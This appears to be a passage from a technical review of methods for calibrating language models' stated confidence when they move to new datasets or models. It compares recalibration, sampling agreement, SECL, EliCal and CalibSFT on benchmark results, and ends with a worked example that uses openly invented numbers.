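The predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as the one trained on TriviaQA, but its level of confidence was wrong. Recalibrating it with about 700 labels fixed nearly all of this error.

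TriviaQA was a favourable test because AUROC was already 0.839 without any correctness training. Damani and colleagues' mathematics-trained classifier ranked answers only slightly better than chance on TriviaQA and worse than chance on SimpleQA, so recalibration could not have made its confidences useful for finding errors.

The predictor transferred better to new models than to a new dataset. It was trained without any answers from Phi-3-mini, yet it ranked that model's MMLU answers better than a predictor trained on them (AUROC of 0.876 against 0.853), with an ECE of 0.017. A team that changes its model may therefore be able to keep its predictor.

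This works because models seem to have little special insight into whether their own answers are correct. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict each other's correctness and their own, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the answers. If that is right, a small predictor should be less useful on a dataset like SimpleQA, where it knows few of the answers.

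The predictor took only about 0.125 seconds per answer, or 7.3 minutes for 3,511 answers. Prompting a model with five similar graded examples instead took about 2.6 seconds per answer. Either way, the user has to run a second model or a second query.

Correcting a model's average confidence does not make it better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. If the RLCR model's ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA is entirely overconfidence, lowering its average confidence by 34 points improves its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.12. That is still slightly worse than the 0.11 it would get by assigning every answer a confidence of 12%, its overall accuracy.

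A single correction also leaves any difference in overconfidence between types of question, such as bridge and comparison questions.

### Using unlabelled questions

Without labels, a user can't measure accuracy on the new dataset, so any correction has to rely on the model's behaviour. The simplest option is to replace stated confidence with agreement among repeated samples. For Llama-3.1-70B, this agreement was only 3 points too high on the single-answer questions in MACE.

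Agreement ranks answers much better on some datasets than on others. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* measures agreement with 20 samples per question. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 on 2WikiMultihopQA. This may be because many 2WikiMultihopQA questions are yes-or-no questions or comparisons of two things, so a model with a slight bias towards one answer can make the same guess every time.

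Sampling 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of compute. A model can instead learn to predict how much its sampled answers would agree, which requires many questions but no reference answers. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.67 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.90 and 0.71 for agreement measured by sampling. On 2WikiMultihopQA their AUROC was only 0.54, because agreement itself was nearly useless there.

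Hedna (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, uses a different signal. A model asked whether its own answer is correct often gives a better-calibrated probability than the confidence it states. Hedna's method, SECL, turns that probability into training data as questions arrive:

1. SECL monitors the model's uncertainty for signs that the kind of question has changed.
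2. When it detects a change, it starts a burst of training on 50 questions.
3. For each question, a frozen copy of the model writes an answer, a confidence and several alternative answers. It then judges whether the answer is true, and SECL adjusts that judgement using the alternatives.
4. If the adjusted judgement and the stated confidence differ by more than one bin, SECL trains a small set of added weights to move the stated confidence towards the judgement.

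Hedna tested SECL on a stream of questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. SECL reduced ECE by 56% to 78% across four small models while training on only 6% to 26% of the questions. It also used less compute than the self-judgement method that supplied its training signal.

These are large reductions for a method without labels, but Hedna notes that calibration improved unevenly across the four domains and traded off against discrimination. The quality of the signal also limits how much SECL can improve. If a model strongly favors a false answer, it is likely to repeat that answer and rate it as correct, so both agreement and SECL would leave it overconfident. The user needs at least some labels to detect this.

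### Training on varied datasets

If no data from the new dataset is available, the alternative is to train on enough other datasets that the model learns general signs that an answer may be wrong. Kamath, Jia and Liang proposed an early form of this idea in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a separate calibrator to predict the errors of a question answering model trained on SQuAD. The calibrator improved when its training data included the model's answers on another dataset, even one not used for testing. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions in a mixture of familiar and new data, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities.

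*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* applies the idea on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, HonestyBench, combines ten factual datasets. The 567,647 training questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel, a set of templated questions. One test uses 37,904 other questions from the same five datasets, and a second uses 32,805 questions from five datasets not used in training: SQuAD, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, MuSiQue and PopQA.

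The accompanying method, EliCal, trains in two stages:

1. **Elicitation.** The model learns to predict how many of its 20 sampled answers will agree with its main answer. This stage uses all the training questions but no reference answers.
2. **Calibration.** The model then learns to predict how many of its sampled answers will be correct, using 1,000 questions with reference answers.

EliCal adds a small set of weights and a layer that outputs the confidence, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model gives its confidence before it answers, so a good answer and a bad one to the same question get the same confidence. The 1,000 labels also take somewhat more work than it sounds, because a judge has to grade 20 answers to each question.

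The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B. "Labels only" means training on correctness without the elicitation stage:

| Dataset | Hops | In training | Agreement, 20 samples | Labels only, 1,000 | EliCal, 1,000 labels | Labels only, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Single | Yes | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | Single | Yes | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA | Multi | Yes | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
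| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi | Yes | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| PopQA | Single | No | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| WebQuestions | Single | No | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| MuSiQue | Multi | No | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Multi | No | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal came within 3 points of training on more than 560,000 labels on each of these datasets, whether single-hop or multi-hop. The labels helped most on 2WikiMultihopQA, where they made up for the poor agreement signal.

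EliCal's average AUROC on the in-domain test was 0.844, reported as about 98% of the best achievable score, 0.862. But a random ranking scores 0.5. Counting only improvement over chance, EliCal achieved 95% of the best achievable for Qwen2.5-7B and 89% for Llama-3-8B.

On four of the five datasets left out of training, AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.80, compared with 0.84 on the datasets used in training. The average across all five was still 0.84 because it weights datasets by size, and the fifth, PopQA, makes up 43% of the questions. PopQA may have been unusually easy because it uses templates, as ParaRel does. MuSiQue isn't completely new either, since some of its chains contain questions from Natural Questions.

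Llama's results were less favourable. On MuSiQue, its AUROC was 0.70 with EliCal and 0.75 with labels-only training on the full set, while agreement among 20 samples gave 0.76. Training isn't always worthwhile for users who can generate that many samples.

EliCal and labels-only training had similarly low ECE in most cases, so 1,000 labels were enough to correct the overall level of confidence without the elicitation stage. That stage mainly improved how confidence ranked the answers. EliCal also ranked answers better on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions differ from the training questions, even when both methods used all the labels.

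### When similar accuracy looks like transfer

Good results on several new datasets may only mean that those datasets are about as hard as the training data. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, then tested them on both datasets and on four new ones: ScienceQA, SportQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge.

Their method, CogAlign, uses reinforcement learning to move the model's stated confidence towards a target for each question. To set the target, it samples ten answers, takes the share that are correct, and adjusts it for how much the wrong ones vary. If seven are correct and the other three all differ, the target is 74%, slightly above 70% because no single wrong answer is a strong alternative to the right one. If all ten are wrong, the target is 0% when they all differ but 25% when they are identical. The 25%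 target represents how strongly the model believes its answer, but it is too high for calibration because every answer was wrong.

On the four new datasets, CogAlign lowered the two models' average ECE from 0.25 to 0.06, slightly below its level on the training datasets. The models were right on about 70% of the training datasets' questions and on 59% to 79% of the questions in each new dataset. Stating the training accuracy as the confidence for every answer would therefore also have given an average ECE of 0.06, so the low ECE alone does not establish complete transfer.

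The rise in average AUROC from 0.57 to 0.67 is better evidence that something useful transferred. The hardest new dataset for Llama was SportQA, where its ECE was 0.14, compared with 0.075 for RewardingDoubt, a method that rewards confidence with a logarithmic score. None of the four new datasets requires open-ended factual answers, so CogAlign's results provide little evidence of how well it would transfer to a dataset such as SimpleQA.

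### Preparing a model before reinforcement learning

Varied training questions can't help much if the model states nearly the same confidence on all of them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) identifies this as a weakness of methods such as RLCR. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model produces, so a model that almost never states 20% gets very little training on when 20% is the right confidence.

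This also limits how well confidence adjusts to a dataset. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The ratio $k$ of the change in confidence to the change in accuracy is therefore 0.25. It would be 1 if confidence had changed as much as accuracy.

The paper's solution, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times. Each response then gets a new confidence, halfway between the share of the 50 responses that are correct and that response's grade (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are correct, a correct response gets 70% and a wrong one gets 20%. The average confidence over the 50 responses is still 40%, the model's accuracy on the question.

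The researchers selected the same number of responses for every confidence value from 0 to 100%, which left 34,900 examples. They trained the model's confidence on all of them but its reasoning and answers only on the correct ones, so it wasn't trained to make mistakes.

They then tested Qwen3-8B on eight datasets outside mathematics, including HotpotQA, MuSiQue, TriviaQA and PopQA. The table shows averages over the eight. Its last row is a constant 50% applied to the answers of the model trained with CalibSFT and then RLCR:

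| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.728 |
| Constant 50% | 45.7% | 0.178 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

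CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but made the ranking worse. The model seems to have learned mainly to be less confident. Because the training examples cover all confidence values equally, their average is about 50%, and always stating 50% would have produced an even lower ECE. On GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time, the same change raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31, which implies that average confidence fell to about 64%.

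Adding RLCR after CalibSFT improved the ranking, raising average AUROC from 0.612 to 0.713, and lowered average ECE by a further 7 points. ECE on GSM8K fell back to 0.03. Across five reinforcement learning methods, starting from CalibSFT always gave a lower average ECE and a higher average AUROC than starting from the untrained model. For RLCR and DCPO, the improvement held across three training runs with different random seeds.

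Within mathematics, confidence also adjusted more to difficulty. After CalibSFT and RLCR, ECE was 0.04 on MATH-500 and 0.12 on MinervaMath. Average confidence on either dataset can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so $k$ must have been at least 0.59.

On the hardest factual datasets, however, the level of confidence was still far too high:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, CalibSFT | ECE, then RLCR | AUROC, CalibSFT | AUROC, then RLCR |
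|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| WebQuestions | 25% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

On PopQA and WebQuestions, RLCR improved the ranking of answers by confidence but increased ECE. Preparing the model required 1.8 million sampled responses, and it was still about 32 points overconfident on PopQA. Because the ranking on PopQA is good, recalibrating on 100 labels from that dataset should correct most of the overconfidence.

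### Moving a HotpotQA model with 200 labels

Suppose a team has trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA and wants to use it on a harder factual dataset. The team has 200 labelled questions and several thousand unlabelled ones. The labelled questions should be a random sample of those the model will answer, and the team should use the same prompt, evidence and judge for them as it plans to use afterwards.

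These are invented results for the 200 questions. The last column shows the confidence after a correction described below.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 57% |
| 55% | 80 | 24 | 30% | 29% |
| 30% | 70 | 11 | 16% | 12% |

Average confidence is 52.5% and accuracy is 30%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the model is clearly overconfident, by about 22 points. Its AUROC is 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.04, so its confidence ranking is well above chance and worth keeping.

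The team's 200 labels are better used for rescaling than for training the model further, because 200 is very few for training. Even with 1,000 labels, labels-only training ranked Qwen2.5-7B's answers on Natural Questions and HotpotQA less well than agreement did.

Temperature scaling is unsuitable because it can't move a confidence of 55% below 50%, but Platt scaling with a slope of 1 can. Here it subtracts 1.11 from the log-odds of every stated confidence, which makes the average confidence match the 30% accuracy and gives the values in the last column.

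The corrected confidences differ from the observed accuracies by about 7, 1 and 4 points. Those accuracies have standard errors of about 7, 5 and 4 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance, and the team has no good reason to fit the slope as well. The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19. Stating 30% for every answer would score 0.21, so most of the improvement comes from correcting the average confidence and the rest from how the confidences rank the answers.

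These scores make calibration look slightly better than it is because the team used the same labels to fit the constant and to test it. The team can avoid this by fitting the constant on 160 labels, testing it on the other 40, and repeating until every label has been used once for testing. It can then fit the final constant on all 200.

If the dataset has two main types of question, the team could correct confidence separately for each. With 100 labels per type, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 6.5 points. Separate corrections are therefore worth trying only if overconfidence differs between the types by more than about 13 points, or two standard errors.

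If the AUROC had been close to 0.5, rescaling would have given almost every answer a confidence of about 30%. The team could then have sampled 20 answers to each question, used the agreement among them as the confidence, and rescaled it with the same 200 labels. Agreement would be worth keeping only if its Brier score on held-out labels were clearly below 0.21, the score for a constant 30%.
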